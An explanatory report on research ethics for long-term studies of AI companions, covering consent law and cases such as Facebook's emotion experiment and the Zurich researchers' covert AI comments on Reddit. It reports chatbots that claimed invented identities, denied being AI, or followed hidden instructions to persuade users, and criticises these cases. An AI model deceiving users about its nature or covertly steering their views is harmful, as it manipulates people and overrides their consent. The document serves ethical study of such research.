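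The EU AI Act sets its own conditions for real-world tests of two kinds of "high-risk" systems. Article 60 covers systems listed in Annex III, such as those for choosing job applicants, and systems that come under the product-safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as the law on toys. A test can last up to six months, with a possible extension of another six, and participants can leave at any time without giving a reason.

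Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the rule that participants must freely give informed consent before a test begins, after receiving clear information about the test's nature, its aims and any inconvenience it may cause them.

These rules probably would not apply to the example study. Most AI companions are not high-risk under the Act, although one that judged emotions from a user's voice might be. The Act also defines real-world testing as a way to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, whereas the example study would measure how a chatbot affects people. A company running a three-year experiment on companionship therefore might not need the informed consent that Article 61 could require for a test of software that sorts job applications. The company would still have to follow data protection law, and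 researchers at European universities would usually need approval under national law or their institution's policy.

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to December 2027. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world testing of AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. None of this brings ordinary AI companions under the consent rule.

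### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general equivalent of the Common Rule. Specific laws and health-service rules cover medicines trials and research on patients, but researchers studying ordinary adults who use a chatbot usually seek approval because their employer or funder requires it.

Two bodies approved the four-week trial that Kirk and colleagues ran: the UK AI Security Institute's Responsible Research Process and a departmental ethics committee at Oxford University. Two sets of reviewers may notice more problems than one set would, but both belonged to institutions whose own staff ran the trial. A private company working alone would not have needed approval from either.

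### One study, four sponsors

Suppose the example study takes place in the United States, the researchers intend to publish the results, and the company makes no medical claims for its chatbot. The same three-year study of 2,000 people could then come under very different rules.

| Who runs the study | Does the Common Rule require approval? | What else may require it? |
|---|---|---|
| A university with a federal grant for the study | Yes | University policy; state law |
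| A university with private money | No | University policy; state law |
| A company and a university together | Only if federal money supports the study | University policy, for the university's part; state law |
| A company alone, with its own money | No | State law, such as Maryland's |

If a federal grant funded the study, the university's board would have to give it a full review and look at it again at least once a year. If the board did this badly, OHRP could investigate. But the grant has to support this particular study. A privately funded chatbot study doesn't come under the Common Rule just because the university receives millions of federal dollars for cancer research.

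If the study were privately funded, the same board might review it in the same way, but only because the university chose to require it. The university could also change its policy halfway through the three years. The board should therefore write the dates of its reviews into the approval, so the researchers and funder know from the start what they have agreed to.

A joint study by a university and a company needs a clear agreement about the company's part. If federal money is involved, both institutions are engaged in the research and the company must accept a board's authority. If the company pays for everything, the university can control what its own staff do, but it may have no power over the chatbot. Before approving the study, the board should insist on a contract that requires the company to report updates in advance and to switch participants back to the ordinary version if the board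 requires it. Without that contract, the company could continue the study without the university's researchers after the board withdrew its approval.

A company working alone would not usually need anyone's approval outside states with laws like Maryland's, though it could pay for a voluntary review. It could call the work a product update rather than a study, release the warmer version to half its users, and then compare the two groups' conversations.

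## What happened when people were experimented on without their consent?

A company that released a warmer chatbot to half its users in this way, without telling them, would be running a platform experiment. In a platform experiment, an online service, or someone using it, changes what users encounter and measures their response. Most of these experiments test things like the colour of a button, but four caused public anger because they affected people's moods, their choice of partner or their beliefs about who was talking to them.

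### Facebook's emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some friends' posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who aren't in the same room. For one group, Facebook's software omitted friends' posts containing a positive word, each with a probability between 10% and 90%. For a second group, it did the same with posts containing a negative word. For two comparison groups, it omitted posts at random. Users could still see all of a friend's posts on that friend's own page.

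People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand and about four more negative words per ten thousand. These effects were 0.02 and 0.001 standard deviations. Hiding negative posts had similarly small effects in the other direction. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest effect would matter on a service of Facebook's size, where it could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

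The figures are only partly reassuring. The researchers counted words and never asked anyone how they felt. An average across about 155,000 people in each group also can't show how a gloomier week affected someone who was already depressed.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Facebook went further and argued that everyone who accepts its terms agrees to any experiment it runs, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2014). Few people would think they were agreeing to that when they opened an account. Forbes reported in 2014 that the data policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

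Kramer worked for Facebook, and his two co-authors had done their part of the work at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided that it did not need to review the study because, according to a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Facebook had done the research independently and Professor Hancock had seen only results, not the data. VentureBeat reported that Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and bioethics, agreed that the rules did not require a review. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, so academics had helped plan an experiment on nearly 700,000 people without any university board considering whether it should go ahead.

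Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal PNAS, told Retraction Watch that the data had presumably existed before the researchers applied to Cornell. The journal did not retract the paper. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), its editor-in-chief accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

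### OkCupid and Koko

In July 2014, a few weeks after the Facebook paper appeared, Christian Rudder, a founder of the dating site OkCupid, wrote in a blog post that his company experimented on people too. OkCupid calculated a match score for each pair of users from their answers to questions. In one test, it told some pairs whose true score was 30% that they were a 90% match. Among these pairs, 17% of first messages led to an exchange of at least four messages, compared with 10% when users saw the true score.

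OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards. No outside board had reviewed the test, and Rudder did not apologize, arguing that every website experiments on its visitors. Little happened afterwards apart from the complaint in Maryland. But the company had knowingly given people false information about a decision that mattered to them, and a user could have spent weeks getting to know someone because of it.

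Koko's test was closer to AI companionship. Koko runs a service on which people in distress receive short supportive messages from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had helped write messages to about 4,000 people. Users writing messages could ask GPT-3 for a draft and then send it, edit it or ignore it. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages written by people alone, and response times fell by half. But Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, and Koko withdrew the feature.

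Many readers took this to mean that Koko had withheld information from vulnerable people. Morris replied that they had misunderstood him and that users had opted in, so the extent to which this was an experiment without consent remains disputed. No ethics board had reviewed the experiment. Morris argued that it would have been exempt, partly because Koko did not plan to publish it, although he had just announced the results publicly.

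### The University of Zurich's AI comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI, and the researchers did not tell the users, the volunteer moderators or Reddit.

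According to Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the researchers generated sixteen possible replies to each post, used a language model to choose the best and posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew only on the post itself, while others came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For a third kind, the researchers first used a model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from everything the poster had written on Reddit, then personalised the reply. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for this step, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent".

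Many replies described invented personal histories. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed comments written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one comment, the supposed writer described how an adult had abused him when he was 15. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, so a person must have seen this one and allowed it.

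Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them and found that 43% claimed some identity for the writer, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a painful experience. A language model has none of these, so the claims were false. They also report that 46% of comments targeted an identity, but they used a language model to label the comments, and even a passing mention of teenagers counted as targeting.

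#### What the ethics committee advised

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received an application in April 2024 for four studies of whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Only the Reddit study involved AI bots. An ethics committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's opinions are not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead in breach of the forum's rules.

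According to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

#### What followed

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the experiment. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise and oppose publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator but replied that the project had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users what had happened.

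Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was sending the university and the researchers formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

The university's later account makes it harder to say who was responsible. It told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers. The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling of users, but first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals. A board can guard against this uncertainty by making its approval end when the responsible researcher leaves, unless the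 institution names a successor.

The committee announced that it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. The university's announcement did not make the committee's opinions binding, so stricter advice will help only if researchers follow it.

The damage is hard to measure. The researchers told the university that the bot "did little harm", but they had not asked the people who replied to it. Individual questionnaires would also miss any harm to the forum as a whole. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asks whether people will still trust that they are debating with humans, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't.

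The experiment produced little scientific knowledge. The draft results suggested that the AI replies were three to six times as successful as human ones at earning deltas. But users award deltas publicly on a website, and a delta doesn't show that anyone's opinion had changed a month later. Some of the users may also have been bots.

### Would asking first have spoiled the results?

Under the Common Rule, American review boards can waive consent for a study that involves no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver, as long as the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. A study that uses identifiable information must also need that information to be identifiable. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform participants afterwards.

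Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, applies similar tests in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would also want the knowledge gained to justify the loss of consent, and she would let people remove their data once they learn of the study. She thinks researchers studying a community need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from a school before studying its pupils.

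Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the Zurich study from the low-risk category, but she admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen it. Boards can look for such problems by reading sample replies, since a team can generate several hundred before it contacts anyone. A board that had read such a sample from the Zurich system would very likely have found an invented victim.

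The Zurich researchers relied on the practicability condition, saying that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". This argument has some merit, because a label on every Reddit comment would probably have changed how people responded. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, a German study, people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

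But researchers can ask people to join a study without telling them which messages come from a machine. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then argued with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. Even studies that expose people to falsehoods can get consent. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, and afterwards corrected what the chatbot had told them.

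*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of the claim. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. Then, for the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots followed secret instructions to argue against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, but didn't know what the researchers had changed.

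The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the study may have affected people's responses. That knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for the small effect, because the people in the open conversation were recruited in the same way, knew the same things, and still shifted readily. The researchers were able to hide a change for two months and measure a very small result with participants who had consented to the study.

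Asking for consent can make a study less realistic. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and Velez and colleagues had to pay participants to have at least ten conversations a week, whereas the Zurich team observed people who had come to the forum for their own reasons. A board could reasonably accept some loss of realism in exchange for consent, especially when other methods can answer part of the question.

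Such methods often exist. Three months before the Facebook paper appeared, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), including Kramer, published *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, which also studied whether emotions spread on Facebook. They found that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and that the posts of their friends in cities where it wasn't raining changed too. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, later studied the same question by observing Twitter users, and cited ethical concerns about manipulating what people see. Both methods are less clean than a randomised experiment because they have to rule out other explanations statistically, but neither required researchers to worsen anyone's mood.

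The Zurich case also shows a problem with the word "impracticable". The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, but they also said they would have refused this experiment. If consent is impracticable only because people would say no, a waiver overrides their refusal.

### The case for testing without asking

Defenders of platform experiments point out that companies change their products anyway. A company may make its chatbot more affectionate for every user without asking anyone, and never find out whether the change made them lonelier. If it gives the new version to only half of its users and compares the results, it exposes fewer people and learns something, so it seems odd to object only to the experiment.

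Many people do object to such experiments. Meyer, who had agreed with Cornell about the Facebook study, led 16 studies in which 5,873 participants judged either a policy or an experiment comparing two policies (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019, *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*). In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety steps by printing them on badges or displaying them on posters. People often accepted either policy for all patients, yet disapproved when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. The same pattern appeared across nine areas of life, and people with more education or scientific knowledge were no less likely to show it.

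No single explanation accounted for the results. Some people seemed to think that a policy needs consent when it applies to half a population but not when it applies to everyone. Others assumed that experts already know what works. Neither belief is a good reason to leave a policy untested, and an ethics board should be careful not to adopt either one.

*Critical Condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, reached a different conclusion about company experiments. In six studies, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. When they found every policy acceptable, they accepted the experiment as well, even if it involved deception and no consent. The two sets of findings differ on whether people dislike experiments as such, but both suggest that a board could usefully ask whether each version would be acceptable if everybody got it.

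OkCupid can't defend its test as a comparison of two reasonable policies, because hardly anyone would accept a dating site that gave all its users false scores. Hardly anyone would accept a forum full of fictional rape survivors either. The defense is stronger for Koko, whose helpers could reasonably use a drafting tool if recipients knew about it. It is strongest for Facebook, which already chose which posts people saw and had no neutral feed to offer them.

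Even so, Facebook's experiment differed from an ordinary adjustment because its researchers had predicted that people who saw fewer cheerful posts would become more negative. They did not check who might be vulnerable or arrange help for anyone who took it badly. Koko's recipients had come to the service because they were struggling, so it was also easy to foresee that discovering a machine's involvement could distress them.

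None of the four groups had a fair chance to refuse. Facebook users could close their accounts, but they had no reason to leave over an experiment they didn't know about. The situation was worse on r/changemyview, where the rules gave people reason to believe that nobody was experimenting on them.

The defenders are right that an untested change can do more damage than a tested one. This is a good reason to examine untested changes more closely, but it doesn't justify a company hiding its tests, particularly when it could ask for volunteers.

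### Hidden changes to an AI companion

If the company in the example study skipped recruitment and secretly gave the warmer version to 1,000 existing users, one of them might be a woman who has talked to her chatbot every night since her divorce. If the chatbot began telling her that it missed her, she might stay up later to talk to it or turn down an invitation. She would notice the change, whereas a Facebook user is unlikely to notice one missing post among hundreds. But she would have no way of knowing that it came from an experiment, and she might reasonably think it was because of something she had said.

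Informing people afterwards, which both Hurst and the Common Rule treat as a safeguard, could be painful here. OkCupid could correct a false score with a message, but the company in this case would have to tell the woman that it had randomly chosen the setting behind the affection she had received since March, and was about to switch it off. Koko's experience suggests that a message can stop being comforting once people learn how it was produced.

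People may also sense a hidden change without identifying it. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, people who used the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. These differences were 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. Their trust in the chatbot did not measurably fall. Someone who depends on an AI companion might find such a suspicion more troubling than someone who uses a chatbot to plan trips.

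A board can learn little about warmth from the small effects in these experiments. Facebook removed some posts from a feed for a week. Velez and colleagues' chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never encountered the subject. A companion would be warm in nearly every reply. The four-week British trial of warm and cold chatbots is a better guide, and it found that warmth made people sadder when conversations ended.

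Some of the problems in the Zurich study would not recur in a study of AI companions. People with an AI companion normally know that they are talking to software, so making the companion warmer would not deceive them about that, although its talk of feelings might mislead them in other ways. Most conversations are private, so there is no forum whose members could lose trust in one another and no moderator to ask for permission.

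A companion company has a weaker excuse for not asking for consent than the Zurich team had. The team could not have shown a consent form to everyone who might read a comment, but the company in the example study can message each user in the app and wait for an answer.

If the Common Rule applied, a board could not waive consent for the example study, because the study involves more than minimal risk. The team doesn't need a waiver, because it can tell all 2,000 participants that some of them will get a chatbot that expresses more affection, without saying who. Some will guess correctly, and their guesses may influence their answers. At the end, the team can ask participants which version they think they had and check how much their guesses affected the results.

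## How can consent stay valid for several years?

Telling 2,000 people that some of them will get a more affectionate chatbot is enough for their consent when they enrol, but that consent covers less of the study as it goes on. By the third year, the company will have changed the chatbot, researchers will know more about the risks, and some participants will have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. Under process consent, researchers treat consent as a series of decisions over the life of the study. They also re-consent participants, asking them again when the study, its risks or its use of data has changed.

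Health researchers and psychologists have decades of practice at keeping consent valid in cohort studies, which follow the same group of people for years. In studies of relationships with AI systems, participants may also grow attached to the system being studied, a problem those researchers did not face with questionnaires.

### How two long-running cohorts ask again

The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC) recruited pregnant women around Bristol, England, whose babies were due in 1991 or 1992. According to *Pioneering Ethics in a Longitudinal Study*, a history of the cohort's ethics committee, the researchers at first sent mothers a leaflet and took consent as implied unless a mother refused, but they required written consent before analysing biological samples. From the age of 12, children had to sign for samples alongside a parent, and at 16 they could consent alone.

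When participants turned 18, researchers asked them to enrol for themselves. *Professionally designed information materials and telephone reminders improved consent response rates* (Boyd, Tilling and colleagues, 2015) describes the pack they were sent, which had a covering letter, a four-page summary, a 32-page booklet and an audio CD. A website gave more detail, so people could choose how much to read. The form had separate questions about staying in the study and about linking its data to official records, including health, school, earnings and criminal records.

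Boyd and colleagues also tested ways to get an answer from 1,950 of these young adults, all recent participants. Only 11% returned the form before any reminder, and 41% had returned it by the end of the trial. Among people who had not replied after three weeks, phone reminders raised the response rate by 6.4 percentage points compared with postcards. Professional design added 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that any of these methods changed what people decided.

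A long-term study needs a rule for participants who don't reply to requests for consent. *Identification of loci involved in childhood visual acuity*, which used data from the ALSPAC cohort, reports that ALSPAC took no official records for people who objected or had not been sent the materials. That rule doesn't exclude people who received the materials and never replied. An ethics board might accept this for exam results, but it should treat silence as refusal for new uses of private conversations with an AI companion.

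ALSPAC also shows the danger of promising too much at the start. The first leaflet assured mothers that nobody would be able to link their answers with their names. The committee's first secretary, Elizabeth Mumford, said this promise "came back again and again to haunt us", because it complicated child protection and requests for help. Questionnaires had to warn people that staff could not reply to unsigned comments. If the example study promised that nobody would read a conversation, the team would have the same trouble when a participant wrote about suicide.

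The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study follows about 12,000 Americans who joined at age 9 or 10 with a parent's permission. University of Colorado Boulder's *Adult Participant*, the consent form at one of the study's sites, invites them to continue as adults. They answer yes or no separately to giving blood, wearing an activity tracker and letting an app record how they use their phone. The form states that some risks are unforeseeable and that participants will be told about significant findings that might affect their willingness to continue. The copy that the ethics board approved in August 2024 is marked version 119, which suggests that the paperwork changes often in a ten-year study.

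Between visits, ABCD keeps in touch with participants through newsletters. The *OHSU ABCD Newsletter* (ABCD Study, 2024), for instance, summarised a webinar on how teenagers had fared in the pandemic. Participants can read in a newsletter what researchers have learned from them, but they don't have to reply, so it can't replace asking for their consent. ABCD did ask participants when it began screening old DNA samples for treatable genetic conditions in autumn 2025. According to the ABCD Study, those aged 18 or over get an explanation first and can refuse the results without leaving the study.

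### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Nobody in 1991 could have listed what geneticists would want to do with a blood sample twenty years later, so ALSPAC used broad consent, in which a person agrees once to a wide range of future research under stated rules. Its version was controversial at the time and even covered "immortalised" cell lines, which can supply more DNA far into the future. The Colorado form also leaves future uses open, but it rules out making such cell lines. Similarly, a company that can't say how researchers will use conversations in 2029 can still name a few things it will never do with them, such as selling them to advertisers.

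Tiered consent lets people choose between levels of participation, and dynamic consent lets them change those choices later while the study keeps them informed. The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study (CHRIS), in northern Italy, combines both with broad consent. According to *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022), the study's 13,393 participants had to accept some conditions to join, such as the storage of their samples. They could choose whether the study might share their data, contact them again or tell them about individual results, and could change these answers online or by phone.

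Between 2011 and 2018, only 22 people, about one in 600, changed a consent choice. The others may have been content with their choices, or they may never have looked at the consent page again. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, although one came more than five years later. This suggests that a study should check early whether people have changed their minds.

There is less evidence about whether people understand what they agree to. *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* reports that participants receive a brochure, watch a nine-minute film and can then question staff. Staff thought the film improved understanding because people asked fewer and more specific questions than they had after a spoken explanation, but boredom could also explain why they asked fewer. Boyd and colleagues tested their materials for readability and with focus groups,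 but their trial measured replies, not understanding. The example study could check understanding directly by asking each person to explain, in their own words, how a warmer chatbot might affect them.

Critics of dynamic consent worry that people who get too many requests will stop reading them and click yes. Mascalzoni and colleagues call this a misconception. CHRIS lets people choose how and how often they are contacted, and 99.7% agreed to further contact. But this is the team's view of its own system, not backed by a formal evaluation, and a health study with visits every few years has few requests to make. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could send far more, so the research team should ask only about changes that matter.

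### Agreeing to an attachment nobody can foresee

People can agree to a risk of unknown size if the researchers admit that it is unknown. The example study's form could say that some people feel sad when their conversations with a warm chatbot end, that trials have lasted only weeks, and that nobody knows what effect three years will have. Participants would find it much harder to predict on the first day how they will feel about continuing once they are attached, because they have nothing to base a prediction on.

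First impressions changed quickly in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. After one week, people who talked about personal matters were 4 points more comfortable sharing private thoughts than people who talked about politics, and after four weeks the difference had grown to 9 points. So somebody who lets researchers store their conversations on the first day may be agreeing to share more intimate material than they expect.

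The first consent should cover only a short period. Four weeks would be sensible, because that is about as long as the large trials lasted and gives people time to learn what the chatbot is like.

But an attached participant may not be able to choose freely when the four weeks are up. They may say yes only because they can't face losing the chatbot. If so, each renewal would be less free than the one before, and the most attached participants, who have the most reason to reconsider, would be the least able to.

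The usual reply is that adults who are attached to a chatbot remain competent, because they can still understand a risk, weigh it and make a decision. People in love agree to operations and take out mortgages without a court deciding for them. In the British trial, the warm versions moved people 14 points along a scale from "tool" to "friend", but participants on average still placed the chatbot nearer to "tool". Overruling such people for their own good would go against the Belmont principle of respect for persons.

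This reply is right about competence, but it doesn't deal with pressure. A bank that gives a married woman a mortgage has no control over her marriage, whereas the people asking for consent in the example study control the chatbot that the participant is afraid of losing. The team can reduce the pressure by having a university employee ask for consent, and by making sure that a refusal doesn't automatically end access to the chatbot.

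### When to ask again

Some changes can't wait for the next scheduled date.

| What has changed | When to ask again | Until the person answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model | An update moves the chatbot's warmth, memory or talk of feelings outside the range in the consent form | Keep the old version running |
| Evidence of risk | New results might make a reasonable person reconsider | Tell everyone promptly; suspend the warmer version if the risk is serious |
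| Use of data | Someone wants conversations for a purpose, or for people, that the form doesn't name | Don't use or share them |
| Owner or sponsor | Another company buys the chatbot, or a new funder gains influence or access | Don't transfer research data |
| The participant's capacity | The person can no longer understand or weigh the decision | Stop the experimental treatment and follow their recorded wishes |

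Model updates need a measurable threshold, because a company can describe almost any update as minor. Among the 100 models that Kirk and colleagues scored, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. If the ordinary chatbot in the example study followed that trend, it would gain almost three points in three years. In a separate test, the warmest version in the trial scored about 2.4 points higher than the unaltered model. The ordinary chatbot could therefore end the study warmer than the "warmer" one was at the beginning, even if nobody decided to change the experiment.

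That trend comes from comparing many companies' models, and one product may not follow it. But the team can put the same test questions to the chatbot before each update and ask participants for consent again if the score falls outside an agreed range. For minor changes, such as a repaired button, a line in the newsletter is enough.

New evidence of risk can also come from an incident. The ABCD Study apologised to participants and said it would contact them after *The New York Times* reported that fringe researchers had gained unauthorised access to data and used it to promote racist pseudoscience. Participants who learn of such an incident may want to stop further sharing, but the Colorado form warns that researchers can't recall data once it has spread widely. It is better to explain that limit before the first release.

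Researchers will sometimes say that asking participants about a new use of their data would take too long. ALSPAC's committee once refused to let a team analyse samples without consent, even though the delay threatened a research assistant's job. A company that wanted to skip consent because of an approaching product launch would have a weaker case than that team did.

A change of owner matters because people entrust their conversations to a particular company and university. *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks* reports that CHRIS publishes rules on what happens if the study ends, and that a committee that includes participants evaluates major changes. The example study could use a similar committee to judge which changes are big enough to put to all 2,000 people. Mothers joined ALSPAC's committee only after four years, and that experience suggests inviting participants early.

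It is best to ask participants in advance what should happen if they lose the capacity to consent. CHRIS participants chose what should happen to their data and samples if they died or became unable to decide. About 86% allowed continued research, 9% wanted the material anonymised and 5% wanted it destroyed. Because these choices differ, a team shouldn't guess them. The example study must also ask about continued participation, including whether participants would want to go on talking to an affectionate chatbot if they had worsening dementia.

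A person's capacity to consent isn't always clear on a given date. Anderson, Iampieri and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Consenting Pediatric Research Participants as Legal Adulthood Approaches*, interviewed 46 parents and 13 autistic teenagers in SPARK, an American autism study. Some parents found questions about guardianship difficult because they didn't yet know how independent their child would be. They were willing to help with re-consent but wanted support and more than one contact.

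### Agreeing not to be told everything

People can agree to learn part of the truth later, as participants in several persuasion trials did. The Common Rule's exemption for benign behavioral interventions allows deception only if participants have agreed in advance that they may be misled. Deciding how much researchers can hold back, and for how long, is difficult.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for about a month with "Day", a companion they had built. The participants knew they would talk to an AI that mimicked human behaviour and that other people might analyse the logs. They didn't know that Day was following one of two strategies. One was to keep digging into a topic even when the person tried to avoid it, and the other was to get "bored" and change the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22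 experienced a sudden change.

The researchers revealed this in a 40-minute interview. Each participant first went through their own conversations and picked out interesting moments. Next they read anonymised extracts from other people's chats, a stage the researchers had also kept from them. Finally they saw what the system had written about them: a psychological profile, a list of memories, advice on how to handle the participant and goals for future conversations. For one person, the system's goals included exploring the roots of their guilt.

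All 22 participants saw their conversations differently afterwards, but they disagreed about whether it mattered. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Another said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. A third would rather not have known, because he expected to keep looking for hooks. Twelve wanted some control over the chatbot's behaviour, such as the ability to stop it digging on days when they were tired.

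Participants could withdraw or take a copy of their data after the debriefing, and the researchers asked for consent again before publishing extracts from two people's chats. These are good safeguards, but the original consent was inadequate in some respects. The researchers had told Day to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it replied that it wasn't an AI. People who agree to talk to software that mimics humans have not obviously agreed to let it deny being software. The consent form should also have said plainly that the researchers were withholding information.

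Participants can reasonably wait a month for a full explanation of a study, but not three years. The example study needs to conceal only which version of the chatbot each person has. It can disclose at the start that the company chose how the chatbot talks about feelings and that the chatbot builds a record of each user. Participants should be able to read their own record whenever they like. Yun and colleagues recommend this kind of openness on demand, which also suits people who would rather not look.

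### May the chatbot ask people to stay?

Each week, participants in the British trial discussed with the chatbot how willing they were to continue in the study. This was one of three tests of the chatbot's influence. The other two were about moral dilemmas and donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues are reporting the results of all three in a separate paper.

The task has a good scientific purpose, because users and regulators ought to know whether a warm chatbot can talk people out of leaving, and an experiment is the best way to find out. But the freedom to leave protects participants when the rest of the safety plan fails. A chatbot that changes someone's mind about a moral dilemma probably does them little harm, but one that persuades them to stay in a study that is making them miserable may take away that protection.

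Participants may not notice the persuasion, either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to use a five-minute conversation to "subtly influence" how people rated an immoral act. It was to use questions and comparisons to raise low ratings and lower high ones, without revealing the direction. Researchers could easily write similar instructions about staying in a study.

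The British trial is somewhat reassuring because about 91% of the people who began talking to a chatbot reached the final session, and drop-out did not differ between the versions. If warmth kept people in the study, the effect was too small to detect in four weeks among paid participants.

A board could reasonably allow such a task in a short trial if participants knew that the chatbot might influence them and made their real decision elsewhere, with a person. It shouldn't allow the task in the example study, where participants could have been attached to the chatbot for years. The warmer version already says that it looks forward to the next conversation, which mildly encourages people to return. That can stay because it is part of what the study tests. But when someone mentions leaving the study, both versions should give the same neutral reply and a link to the university team. Researchers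 who want to measure persuasion can use a smaller decision, such as whether to chat for another five minutes.

### A consent schedule for the example study

Suppose that all 2,000 people enrol on 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | The team sends a letter, a short summary, a full booklet and a film. Nobody can sign for two weeks. |
| 1 March 2027 | Each person talks to a university employee and explains the main risks in their own words. They answer separate questions about taking part, storage, sharing, further contact and lost capacity. Consent to the assigned chatbot lasts four weeks. |
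| 29 March 2027 | Having tried the chatbot, they decide whether to continue for the rest of the first year. |
| 1 June 2027, then every three months | The regular questionnaire asks whether they still want to take part and links to their earlier choices. |
| 1 March 2028 | They read a one-page account of updates and new evidence, then decide about the second year. |
| 1 March 2029 | They do the same for the third year. |
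| 28 February 2030 | The team reveals who had which version and asks whether it may go on using their conversations. |

This asks for a full decision five times in three years, which should not exhaust anyone. The quarterly question takes a few seconds.

People who don't answer a renewal within two weeks should get a phone call from the university. If only 11% replied before any reminder, as in the ALSPAC trial, staff would need to call about 1,780 people, which would take about 300 hours at ten minutes each. A question inside an app that people open every day should get a much higher response rate. Anyone who still hasn't answered after several calls should leave the experiment on the same terms as someone who withdraws.

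Unscheduled changes would follow the same pattern. If the company plans an update for 11 October 2027 and tests show that it would push the ordinary version outside the agreed range, the team would write to everyone by 27 September with examples of the new version's replies. Participants would then have two weeks to try the new version and decide, while the old one kept running.

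## Who should be allowed to take part?

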